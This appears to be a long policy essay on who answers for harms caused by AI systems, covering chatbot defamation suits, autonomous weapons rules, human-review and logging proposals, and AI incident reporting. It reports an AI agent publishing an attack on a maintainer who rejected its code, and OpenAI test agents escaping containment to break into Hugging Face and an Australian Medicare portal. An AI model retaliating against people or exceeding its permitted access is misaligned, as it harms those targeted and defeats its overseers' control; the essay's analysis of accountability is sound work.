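Starbuck relies mainly on what Google did after he complained. He says he alerted the company on social media in 2023 and 2024, and that its legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements came after those letters. If the letters described the same falsehoods, and the responsible employees read them and did nothing, he would have evidence of the defendant's knowledge, which Walters lacked. But the judge has not seen the letters, so it is not yet clear what he told Google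 in them.

The plaintiff in such a case must eventually show actual malice in the individuals responsible for the publication, not just in the company as a whole. This raises the problem of many hands again, because Google's lawyers may have known about the falsehoods without being able to change the model, while the engineers who could change it may never have seen the letters. Adams noted that managing such a tool is "certainly a team effort" and declined to rule out that the legal department was among those responsible. If a later court rules that out, a company could make itself harder to sue, though arguably more blameworthy, by keeping complaints away from its engineers.

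Google objected that Starbuck had not explained how the company could have fixed the problem. A language model can repeat a false accusation in different words, so the problem is harder to fix than by deleting a web page. But a company can block answers about a named person, which would at least limit the damage while it looks for a better solution.

Some of Starbuck's evidence comes from the chatbot itself, whose output included claims that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately engineered it to harm political opponents. Google pointed out that Starbuck calls the chatbot unreliable and then relies on it. Adams allowed the claims for now because they are conceivable, but they are very weak evidence. A language model generates statements about its own design in the same way as its other answers, and it normally has no access to a company's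 usage records. Google's records and employees would be much better evidence on both points.

The case could still fail. A Google spokesman told Bloomberg Law that the company discloses the problem of hallucinations and that a creative enough user can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading. If Starbuck provoked the statements himself and nobody else saw them, they would not count as published. He will have to prove his assertion that his children, his colleagues and two people who approached him had seen false claims.

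### Falsehoods that leave no record

Starbuck and the German publishers knew what the AI systems had written about them, but many victims of false AI output do not know what the system wrote. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. On ChatGPT's advice, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide, which poisoned him and put him in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors could not retrieve the conversation, so they never learned exactly what the chatbot had told him.

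He has no defamation claim, because the falsehood was about salt, not a person. He might sue for negligence or claim the product was defective, but he would need to prove what it told him. DeVerna and colleagues point out that only the user and the company can see such an exchange. Fluent, confident writing also gives users no sign that anything is wrong, so someone who is falsely reassured by a chatbot about a symptom may never connect that reassurance to a late diagnosis.

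In their preprint, they argue from cases like this one and do not estimate how many there are. Someone may well be to blame in this case, perhaps for releasing a chatbot that gives dangerous advice without a warning, but nobody can check without the text.

### The person who runs an agent

An OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a minor improvement to the code library matplotlib, for a task the project had set aside for beginners. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a human to be involved in contributions. The agent then searched his earlier work for signs of hypocrisy and, in February 2026, published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports Shambaugh's estimate that about a quarter of online commenters took the agent's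 side.

The operator came forward anonymously later that month. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he described the project as a "social experiment" and claimed he had neither ordered the post nor read it before it went online. His everyday messages to the agent were short, such as "Respond how you want". He also released the file that defined its personality, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions, push back when necessary and champion free speech. The file contained no instruction to attack anyone, and it included a rule against being an "asshole".

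The operator's account may be untrue. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thinks an OpenClaw agent might well publish a hit piece by itself, but says an operator can just as easily prompt one to do it and stay in full control. Shambaugh believes the operator. Full logs from the agent could show whether the account is true.

Even if every word is true, the operator is in much the same position as Himmelreich's commander, and the case does not look like a responsibility gap. He chose the agent's personality, gave it its own accounts and let it publish without approval. He could not have predicted that it would go after Shambaugh, but he could have expected a combative agent with a blog to attack somebody. He left it running for six days after the post appeared. He had also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything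 the agent was doing, which made it less likely that anyone else would stop it.

Legal liability would be less certain, even if Shambaugh learned the operator's name. American law generally protects opinions, and the accusations of "prejudice" and "gatekeeping" are mostly opinion, although Shambaugh also disputes some of the post's factual claims.

The operator explained himself and apologised "if" the experiment had harmed Shambaugh. But he chose when to do so and what to reveal, and he faced no known penalty. Under Bovens's definition this is not accountability, because nobody could sanction him or require him to answer further questions. People have long published attacks anonymously, but they used to have to do the research and writing themselves, which an agent now does for almost nothing.

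When the news site Ars Technica covered the story, it published apparently AI-generated text as direct quotations from Shambaugh and then retracted the article, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*. In that case, Shambaugh knew whom to complain to and could hold the publisher to its standards.

### The company that blames an insider

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, began answering unrelated questions, including some about baseball, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. DeVerna and colleagues note that Grok's replies appear in public feeds, so people can see them without asking it anything.

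xAI said the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions early on 14 May. According to the company, the change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had evaded the usual review. xAI did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor its answers around the clock.

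It was the second time that year xAI had blamed a single employee. In February users had found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. A senior engineer blamed a new colleague who had made the change without asking.

If xAI's account of the May incident is accurate, the unnamed employee deserves blame, but so do the managers who, despite the warning of the February incident, let one person change what a chatbot told a very large audience. The account may be incomplete. Musk had made similar claims about South Africa himself, so outsiders wondered who had wanted the change, but no public evidence shows that he ordered it. Because xAI investigated itself and published only its conclusions, outsiders could not tell whether it had found the right person.

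The incident is better evidence for misplaced blame than for a responsibility gap. By xAI's own account, the model was following an instruction a person had given it, not acting on something unexpected it had learned. But the posts were about a country and not an identifiable person, so hardly anyone could sue, and the company answered mainly to public opinion.

xAI's new safeguards did not prevent a worse episode in July, when Grok praised Adolf Hitler. This time the company apologised and blamed an update to its own system that had been active for 16 hours.

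### The actor who hides

Some people use AI to deceive and try to hide that they were behind it. In October 2025 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described PRISONBREAK, its name for a network of more than 50 fake accounts on X that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. On 23 June 2025, while Israel was bombing Evin prison in Tehran, one of the accounts posted a video that seemed to show an explosion at the prison gate. The video was AI-generated, but some news organisations shared it as real.

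The Citizen Lab inferred who was behind the network largely from when the video was posted. The accounts shared it so soon after the attack that someone had probably prepared it beforehand, which would have required knowing the target in advance. After considering other explanations, the researchers concluded that the most likely operator was an Israeli government agency or a contractor working closely with one. They did not prove this, could not identify the agency, and named no individual who had ordered or made the video.

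As far as is publicly known, nobody has been charged over it. The people behind the network presumably knew the video was fake and wanted others to believe it, so they meet both the control and the knowledge conditions for blame. AI only made the work cheaper. DeVerna and colleagues warn that "swarms" of AI agents could go further by posing as many independent people who happen to agree.

When governments cannot find the author of a falsehood, they can regulate the platform that carries it. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) counted 71 new laws, proposals and policies on false or harmful online information in 2025, compared with 11 in 2016. These measures increasingly give duties to platforms as well as to the people who write or share falsehoods. But if a platform pays a fine and the author stays hidden, the author loses only some accounts.

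### The lawyer who signs

Courts have found it much easier to assign responsibility when lawyers cite cases that a chatbot invented. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit against an airline, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and a colleague signed the resulting document without reading the cases it cited, several of which did not exist. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using AI for research, but the rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file. He also faulted the two lawyers for standing by the citations after the court questioned whether the cases existed.

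In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from a case after one had added invented citations from ChatGPT and the others had let the court filings go out under their names. She did not punish their firm, because she found that it had taken reasonable steps to prevent this.

A lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies that he has made a reasonable inquiry into its contents, so the failure to check is itself the offence. Judges in these cases therefore did not have to ask what ChatGPT intended or whether OpenAI could have predicted the error. The falsehood is also easy to detect, because whether a case exists is a clear matter of fact and the opposing side has every reason to check.

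A lawyer who signs a filing usually has the time, training and authority to check its citations, so he is not a moral crumple zone. An analyst who has a minute to approve a target formally has a similar duty but much less chance to fulfil it. The legal cases therefore strongly support the view that people remain responsible, but only for people who have a real opportunity to check. They are weaker evidence that punishment deters, because courts have dealt with hundreds of filings with false citations since 2023.

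A chatbot with millions of users gives too many answers for people to sign each one, but a publisher that runs a few dozen articles a day could easily require a signature on each. Many newspapers already do something similar when an editor approves a story.

### If the doctor sued

The news site whose AI agents falsely accused a doctor of fraud had no such editor on duty at three in the morning. An American court would probably treat the doctor as a private person, so she would have to prove only negligence, not actual malice. She would have a good case against the site, because its editor had let the last agent check articles against a summary instead of the court record.

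The developer that rented its language model to the site would be harder to sue, because nobody there had heard of the doctor, just as nobody at OpenAI had heard of Walters. If she had already told the developer that its model kept naming her as a criminal, her position would be closer to Starbuck's.

The sites that copied the story might avoid all liability if they reprinted it word for word, because Section 230 can protect those who pass on other people's text. The law might then excuse editors who deserve some of the blame for not checking the story when they could have.

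People who believe in a responsibility gap need a version of this story in which the site was careful. Suppose it had tested its agents thoroughly, made them check every name against the court record, and employed an editor who read each article with reasonable care, but the false accusation still got through. The doctor would probably lose in an American court because nobody had been negligent. In Germany she could still ask a court to stop the site from repeating the accusation, but she would probably get no compensation for the patients she lost.

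## Proposals to keep a person in control of the decision

Campaigners against autonomous weapons usually call for "meaningful" human control because a person can take part in a decision without controlling it. A soldier who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but doesn't judge whether to fire. Meaningful human control requires that a person understand, direct and be able to stop a system well enough to answer for what it does. This leaves open how to check whether a particular system meets the requirement.

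### Tracking and tracing

The best-known answer comes from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapt a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people control an action if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to a whole arrangement of people, machines and institutions, and set two conditions:

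- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. If the relevant facts change, its behaviour should change too.
- **Tracing:** its behaviour leads back to at least one person, among those who designed or use it, who understands what it can do and knows that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A missile-defence system that fires by itself could meet both if it reliably avoids hitting airliners and its commander knows when it is likely to fail.

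In the imagined air strike, the army bombed the house because a militia officer supposedly lived there, but the program was responding to his old phone. After he sold the phone to the shopkeeper, the reason for the attack no longer held but the score stayed at 91, so tracking failed. If the officials' account is right, tracking also failed at Minab, where the site remained a recommended target long after it had become a school.

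It is less clear whether the strike meets the second condition, tracing. The official who set the threshold knew that about one in ten of the buildings would be selected by mistake. If he also knew that he might have to answer for those mistakes, the strike can be traced to him and the condition is met. Someone could then be blamed, but the system would still have bombed the wrong house. Better tracking might have saved the family, whereas tracing mostly helps after a harm has occurred.

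The news site's three AI agents fail the tracking condition for a similar reason. The relevant fact was that the doctor appeared in court as a witness, but the last agent checked the article only against a faulty summary, so nothing in the court record could have stopped publication. The editor knew that language models make mistakes, but to meet the tracing condition she would also have had to understand which document the agent was checking the article against.

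It is hard to decide whose reasons a system should track. A propagandist's network of fake accounts may respond perfectly to what he wants. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond to moral reasons, so they would have to say that the network is not under meaningful human control, even though the propagandist controls it completely. Their conditions are therefore better read as a standard for acceptable systems than as a test of who is in charge. The conditions can also be met to different degrees, and the theory sets no limit on how many wrong houses a program may select as targets before it stops tracking the right reasons.

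### What the current rules require

Governments have mostly chosen vaguer words.

| Rule | What it covers | What it requires | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Internal policy of the Defense Department |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems, except military ones | People can understand, override and stop the system | Law, but these duties do not yet apply |
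| Geneva experts' text, September 2026 | Lethal autonomous weapons | "Control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law of war | Not binding |

The American directive dates from 2012, and the Defense Department revised it in January 2023. It does not require a person to approve each attack. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government explained that the "appropriate" level of human judgment is flexible and can differ between weapons and situations. Judgment about how, when, where and why to use a weapon can be enough, even if nobody steers the weapon.

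The directive is more specific about what must happen before a weapon reaches the battlefield. The military has to test it under realistic conditions and give trained operators an interface they can readily understand. Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. A program like Maven only recommends targets, so it is not an autonomous weapon and does not need that approval.

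Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to civilian systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used to assess job applicants or eligibility for benefits. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard the output or stop the system. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people from biometric data at a distance, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

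These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover a European army's target list.

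The news site's agents would probably not count as high-risk either. But Article 50 of the same Act requires publishers to disclose when AI has generated text meant to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. Publishers who want to avoid the label therefore have a reason to employ an editor, but careless ones may be tempted to claim a review that hardly took place.

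### The Geneva text of September 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, which have added protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its text by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026.

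A draft from the previous December, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should provide this by limiting a weapon's targets, where and how long it operates, and how many attacks it can make. They should also be able to deactivate the weapon in time and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention.

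The adopted text is weaker than the drafts. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes that removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States sought flexibility on human judgment in particular.

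Those deletions matter for both of the philosophers' conditions. It is hard to show that a weapon tracks the right reasons if its behaviour is unreliable, or to trace an attack to someone's understanding if nobody can explain it. The experts kept a requirement about understanding but softened it. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the revised draft required only that a weapon's use and effects *can* be understood. The tracing condition is stricter, because it requires that somebody actually understands them.

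States also disagree about how much the agreed wording requires. Before the text was adopted, Türkiye said, according to another United Nations transcript, that the phrase "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control of a weapon. Because the group works by consensus, it may settle on phrases that every government can interpret as describing what it already does.

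The text's definition leaves out most of the systems that have caused controversy in Gaza and Iran. It covers weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention in those tasks. The chair distinguished between a specific group of targets that military personnel have chosen, such as a particular enemy formation, and a class of targets from which the weapon chooses. The definition clearly covers the weapon only in the second case. An analyst who approves a house from a list has formally selected it, however little she checked, so even a strong treaty based on this definition would not apply to software like Lavender or Maven.

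### Whether a new treaty is needed

By September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 members of the convention, a small majority of its membership. The first of their three main arguments concerns legal clarity. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria warned that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law. If each army decides for itself how much human judgment is appropriate, an investigator has no common standard for finding that an army provided too little.

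Supporters also want rules that go beyond existing law. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, because a machine may not recognise that a soldier is wounded or surrendering. It would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and missiles. The status of a radar station rarely changes, but a civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops and stop being one when they get off, and a weapon may not detect the change.

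The third argument is about accountability. In den Bosch told Reuters in March, as ThePrint reported, that some states want new rules to close supposed gaps in a body of law that places obligations on states and individuals, not machines. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, warns that these weapons erode accountability for violations.

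Russia replies that international humanitarian law already applies fully to these weapons and that it has seen no convincing argument for further restrictions. It accepts that humans must control them but wants each state to decide how, and it claims the weapons could reduce harm in war. India does not want rules that impede legitimate research or stigmatise new technology, and would rather the experts continue their discussions. In the same United Nations transcript, the United States proposed that the experts work out how existing rules apply and that states voluntarily share their practices.

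These states are right that existing law already forbids an army to use an autonomous weapon to attack indiscriminately. But states can still disagree about what the law requires. An officer must take feasible precautions, for example, which could mean checking every target or only choosing a suitable area. The case for a treaty is therefore strongest where it would settle such questions, as the ICRC's proposed bans would. The case is weaker on accountability, because a treaty that binds states would not by itself make any officer guilty of a crime.

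Opponents of a treaty can also argue that countries would struggle to verify each other's compliance, because the same drone may wait for approval or attack by itself depending on a software setting. And if the states that build and use most of these weapons stay out, a treaty will mainly bind countries that had no plans to use them. Supporters can answer that clear rules may still influence manufacturers and allies.

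The review conference of November 2026 did not resolve the dispute. Before it began, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and under the consensus rule even one objection can block it. The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told reporters that it had agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" (reported by Yeni Şafak).

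The experts now have a mandate for 2027 and 2028. A News reports that they will develop an instrument on applying humanitarian law to autonomous weapons and recommend in 2028 what legal form it should take. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" because a binding treaty remains possible. According to another A News article, the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and urged states to act on a resolution that 163 of them had backed in a General Assembly committee in October. The General Assembly doesn't need consensus, so supporters could start negotiations there, though probably without some major military powers.

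### When required review makes a bad system acceptable

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, doubts that requiring a human reviewer protects people. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some stressed that officials keep their discretion, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green found two problems with them.

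First, he argues from earlier research that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. They defer to bad advice, as the work on automation bias suggests, and when they override an algorithm, they often do so wrongly. Second, the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a flawed system. An agency can answer any complaint about errors by saying that a person makes the final decision. Blame then falls on the front-line worker instead of the agency and its supplier.

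In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his sentence because the judge had considered a proprietary risk score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use such scores with written warnings about their limits, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The judge's discretion thus became part of the reason for accepting a tool whose workings neither the judge nor Loomis could inspect. The court did not require evidence that judges who read the warnings would give the score the right weight.

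Green proposes a two-stage process that would shift the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. First, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and present evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. Second, the public would review the justification and evidence, and the agency could adopt the system only with democratic approval. If tests showed that reviewers missed most of the algorithm's errors, the agency could not answer them by promising that reviewers would be more careful.

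This is a better response to the evidence than requiring another signature. It would also have meant asking the ministry official in the imagined air strike for evidence that an analyst could catch the program's errors, which the official apparently did not have. Applying it to weapons is harder because an army will not publish its targeting methods for comment. A parliamentary committee or an inspector with security clearance could review the evidence instead, though outsiders would have to trust them.

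Human review can still be useful despite Green's criticism. Lawyers, for example, can catch nearly every invented case by looking it up. Green's proposal allows for this, since an agency could present that sort of evidence. His survey does not justify removing the reviewer and keeping the flawed system.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

In *Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard ask whether someone can close the responsibility gap by volunteering to take responsibility. They describe a "moral gambit" in which a person designs or deploys an autonomous weapon knowing that it may do something nobody intended, hopes that it won't, and accepts beforehand that she will be responsible if it does. For this to count as meaningful moral responsibility, others must attribute it to her fairly, and she must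 accept it as a judgement of her own character.

Himmelreich holds the commander responsible for the risk he took, whether or not he agreed to be. Taddeo and Blanchard go further, because in their account the person who makes the gambit also accepts responsibility for the unforeseen result. They consider this permissible only for non-lethal autonomous weapons. One reason to agree is that an officer who uses a lethal one is gambling with other people's lives. If an autonomous jammer disables the wrong radio mast, the officer can apologise and the army can replace the mast, but accepting blame does nothing for a person killed by a lethal weapon.

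It is also doubtful that consenting to take the blame makes a person blameworthy, since a captain who promises to take responsibility for the weather has not caused the storm. A promise can more easily create duties, such as explaining what happened, resigning or paying compensation. It may matter most morally before the weapon is used, because someone who expects to answer for every outcome has reason to ask for more tests.

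Military incentives weaken even that benefit. Armies reward officers for completing missions, and a lieutenant whose superiors order her to deploy a weapon is hardly free to refuse responsibility for it. Senior commanders and ministers have more choice, but they benefit from the weapon's speed immediately and may be held to account only years later, after they have changed jobs, or not at all if the strike is secret or nobody prosecutes. The greatest risk may therefore fall on people who had no real choice about accepting responsibility. An army could reduce this problem by requiring the senior official who approves a weapon to accept responsibility by name, but the promise would matter only if someone else could enforce it.

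### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time for each case, and an organisation can calculate in advance whether she will have it. Suppose six reviewers each spend five hours a day on cases. If each case takes 15 minutes, they can review 120 a day between them. If the software produces 400 a day, the organisation has to find more reviewers or leave 280 cases undecided. The same six people could review 5,400 a day at the 20 seconds per target that one Israeli officer reported, so an organisation can easily hide a shortage of reviewers by assuming shorter reviews. When time runs out, an unreviewed target or article should wait, because if it goes ahead automatically the reviewer has only a chance to object.

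The person making the decision also needs information about the case and the software. She can learn little from a score of 91 unless she knows what produced it, how old the data are and which mistakes the program usually makes. Hiding the score until she has recorded her own view may help, since she will then have to explain a disagreement instead of simply accepting the number. This takes longer and would make little sense for routine cases with a clear answer.

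The person in control of the decision has real authority to refuse only if her refusal stops the action. A superior may have good reasons to overrule her, but he should have to read her objection and sign the decision himself.

Finally, the reviewer must be able to refuse without being penalized. A formal right to refuse means little if a military reviewer's promotion depends on how many targets she approves, or if an editor loses her bonus whenever she holds back a popular story. Refusing can also do harm, for instance when a rocket crew spared by a refusal goes on to fire on a town, so reviewers should still have to explain their refusals. The protection should cover refusals made in good faith, and superiors should question careless approvals at least as often as mistaken refusals.

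Existing rules only partly meet these needs. The EU's AI Act requires that overseers have information, training and the authority to intervene, but it sets no minimum review time and does not specifically protect someone who refuses to follow the system. The American directive requires training and clear interfaces for weapons, but it also sets no minimum review time.

Sometimes a person has no time to review a decision, as when a defence system has seconds to stop an incoming rocket. People can still control the system by deciding beforehand what it may fire at, where and for how long, and by switching it off when an airliner approaches. Asking a crew member to approve each shot as well would mainly create another moral crumple zone, in which a person is blamed for an outcome they had little control over.

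## Proposals to trace the harm and make someone answer for it

Even a reviewer with enough time, information and authority will sometimes approve a mistake. Investigators must then work out what happened before anyone can judge who was at fault, but the evidence may not exist. The US military, for example, could not determine whether it had used AI in certain strikes in Iraq. Many proposals therefore start with better records.

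### What a log can show

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) lists six kinds of information that a decision log should contain: the data available at the time, the logic applied, links to other systems, evidence of the decision's quality, any human override, and time stamps that expose later tampering.

He distinguishes a log that lets investigators repeat a decision from one that lets them judge it. Suppose a fraud-detection model gives a fraudulent payment a score of 0.72, and the payment goes through because staff review only those that score at least 0.75. Investigators can rerun the model and confirm the score. To find out whether anyone was careless, they also need to know why the threshold was 0.75 and whether it suited payments of that kind. In the imagined air strike, if the log held only the house's score and the analyst's approval, investigators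 would focus on the analyst. They would also need the official's reasons for setting the threshold at 80.

Solozobov concedes that his records cannot show whether a human review was genuine. A reviewer can open every file and type a plausible reason without thinking, so an army would still have to test its reviewers with targets it knows to be wrong.

By his scoring, software that follows fixed rules can fully supply five of the six kinds of information, while AI agents can supply none. Their work passes through so many models, tools and companies that the record is fragmented. He inferred these scores from how such systems are built, without measuring real logs. Zero looks too pessimistic. In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions,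 according to *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026).

Those actions do not explain how the attack became possible. OpenAI had instructed the system to pursue advanced hacking, reduced its tendency to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. Investigators needed OpenAI's records as well as the victim's to judge those decisions. Attackers could use such records to find security weaknesses, so companies have a legitimate reason to keep parts of them secret.

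Keeping logs also puts privacy at risk. The doctors who treated the man poisoned by sodium bromide could not retrieve his conversation with ChatGPT. A saved copy would have shown what the chatbot told him and whether it gave a warning. But a company that kept every conversation like this would hold millions of people's questions about their health, which hackers could steal and courts could demand. One compromise is to let users save and release their own conversations, and to require long-term storage only for actions that affect other people, such as publishing an article or approving a target.

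### Tying an agent to its operator

A log is of limited use if nobody knows whose agent it describes. For more than a week, nobody could identify the operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that published an attack on a volunteer programmer. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests two ways to give an agent a stable identity. It could be registered with a trusted authority, as companies are, or have a cryptographic address, which lets others check that the same key signed different messages.

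A cryptographic address alone would have linked MJ Rathbun's posts to one another but revealed little else about the agent. A registry could have given investigators the operator's name on the first day. It could work like car number plates, which everyone can see but only certain authorities can trace to the owner.

A government could abuse such a registry to find dissidents who use agents to publish anonymously. Operators can also evade it by deleting any built-in identifier from open-source software, such as the software MJ Rathbun ran on. Websites could refuse unregistered agents, but because an agent can pose as a human, the sites might end up demanding identification from everyone. It therefore makes more sense to require registration for risky actions, such as moving money, than for posting a comment.

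### Assigning duties before anything goes wrong

A responsibility matrix is a table, drawn up before a system is used, that assigns each task to a particular person or team. In *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, Khachatryan wants armies to embed one in the metadata and logs of every military AI system. It would cover every stage from collecting data to reviewing attacks, so that investigators could trace a fault to its source years later. He also wants legal, technical and operational authorities to sign recurring legal reviews.

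Part of the matrix for the strike on the school in Minab might have looked like this. The second column is hypothetical, and the third is based on accounts from unnamed officials and from Palantir.

| Duty | Who might have held it | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the site's classification current | Defense Intelligence Agency | An analyst recorded changes in a system that did not connect to the main targeting database |
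| Flag old or conflicting data | Palantir or Centcom | Some Centcom personnel expected Maven to do it; Palantir said it was not responsible |
| Check for civilians | Centcom's civilian-harm team | No one from the team reviewed the site |

A matrix would have helped most with the second row. To fill it in, Centcom and Palantir would have had to decide before the war began who was checking for stale data.

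An army would probably keep the matrix secret, because publishing it could expose officers to reprisals and reveal how the army selects targets. An inspector with security clearance could still use it. The matrix could also create a moral crumple zone if it assigns a junior officer a duty she has no means to perform. It should therefore record the staff and time available for each duty. An entry assigning 1,000 targets to a civilian-harm team of one would have shown the problem before the first strike.

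### Eighty-four days

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It hacked the portal after failing to get non-public data from another agency, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports these details, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

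OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal 84 days after the breach, by the count in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. It took another nine days for the news to reach the prime minister's office. (Some dates differ by a day because of time zones.)

| Stage | Days | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to discovery, 18 June to 11 August | 54 | OpenAI, by monitoring the agent as it ran |
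| Discovery to notice, 11 August to 10 September | 30 | OpenAI, by reporting sooner |
| Notice to the prime minister's office, 10 to 19 September | 9 | The Australian government |

A duty to report within three days of discovery would have cut 27 of these 93 days. Most of the delay came before OpenAI discovered the breach, which it did only in a later review of billions of agent runs. The company now monitors tests in real time, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said this let it notify New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

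ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that OpenAI told the government it had spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts". That work may justify a delay of a few days, but the company could have sent a short warning first and the details later. It finally wrote to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and they did not see the message for almost 36 hours.

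OpenAI's voluntary framework puts incidents that affect third parties on a "Slow Track" for publication. This is sensible while a security hole remains open, as long as the victim is told immediately. But victims can also have reasons to keep an incident quiet. The Australian agency's security chief, for example, wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything without mutual consent. A reporting law should therefore also require notice to a regulator, which has less reason to protect either side from embarrassment.

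### What a duty to report would require

In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. One recommendation was to "consider" mandatory reporting, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) notes, though some headlines described it as settled. The official announcement set no deadline or penalty and did not define when a model is out of control.

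How a reporting law defines an incident may matter more than how soon it requires a report. A California law, SB 53, already requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days of discovery, but it counts losing control of a model only if that causes death or injury. The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified, and even if it had, the report to California would not necessarily have reached Australia.

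A reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for incidents, because a company that finds nothing has nothing to report. Australia expects to give companies some protection from penalties if they report on time, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Requiring regular searches would also help. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and said it had found no similar cases on Australian sites.

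OpenAI is not expected to face consequences over the Medicare incident. HeadTopics says the agent broke no current law, but the police said they were not investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime. Australian law does prohibit computer intrusions, but such crimes normally require a person with a guilty state of mind, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agent to enter the portal.

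The review therefore suggested considering an offence of failing to prevent an AI system's misconduct. Australia already has a similar offence for foreign bribery. A company is guilty if people working for it pay bribes, unless it had adequate procedures to stop them. Prosecutors do not have to prove that an executive wanted the bribe paid. Under an equivalent AI offence, OpenAI would have had to defend running an agent without the usual safeguards and failing to notice the breach for 54 days.

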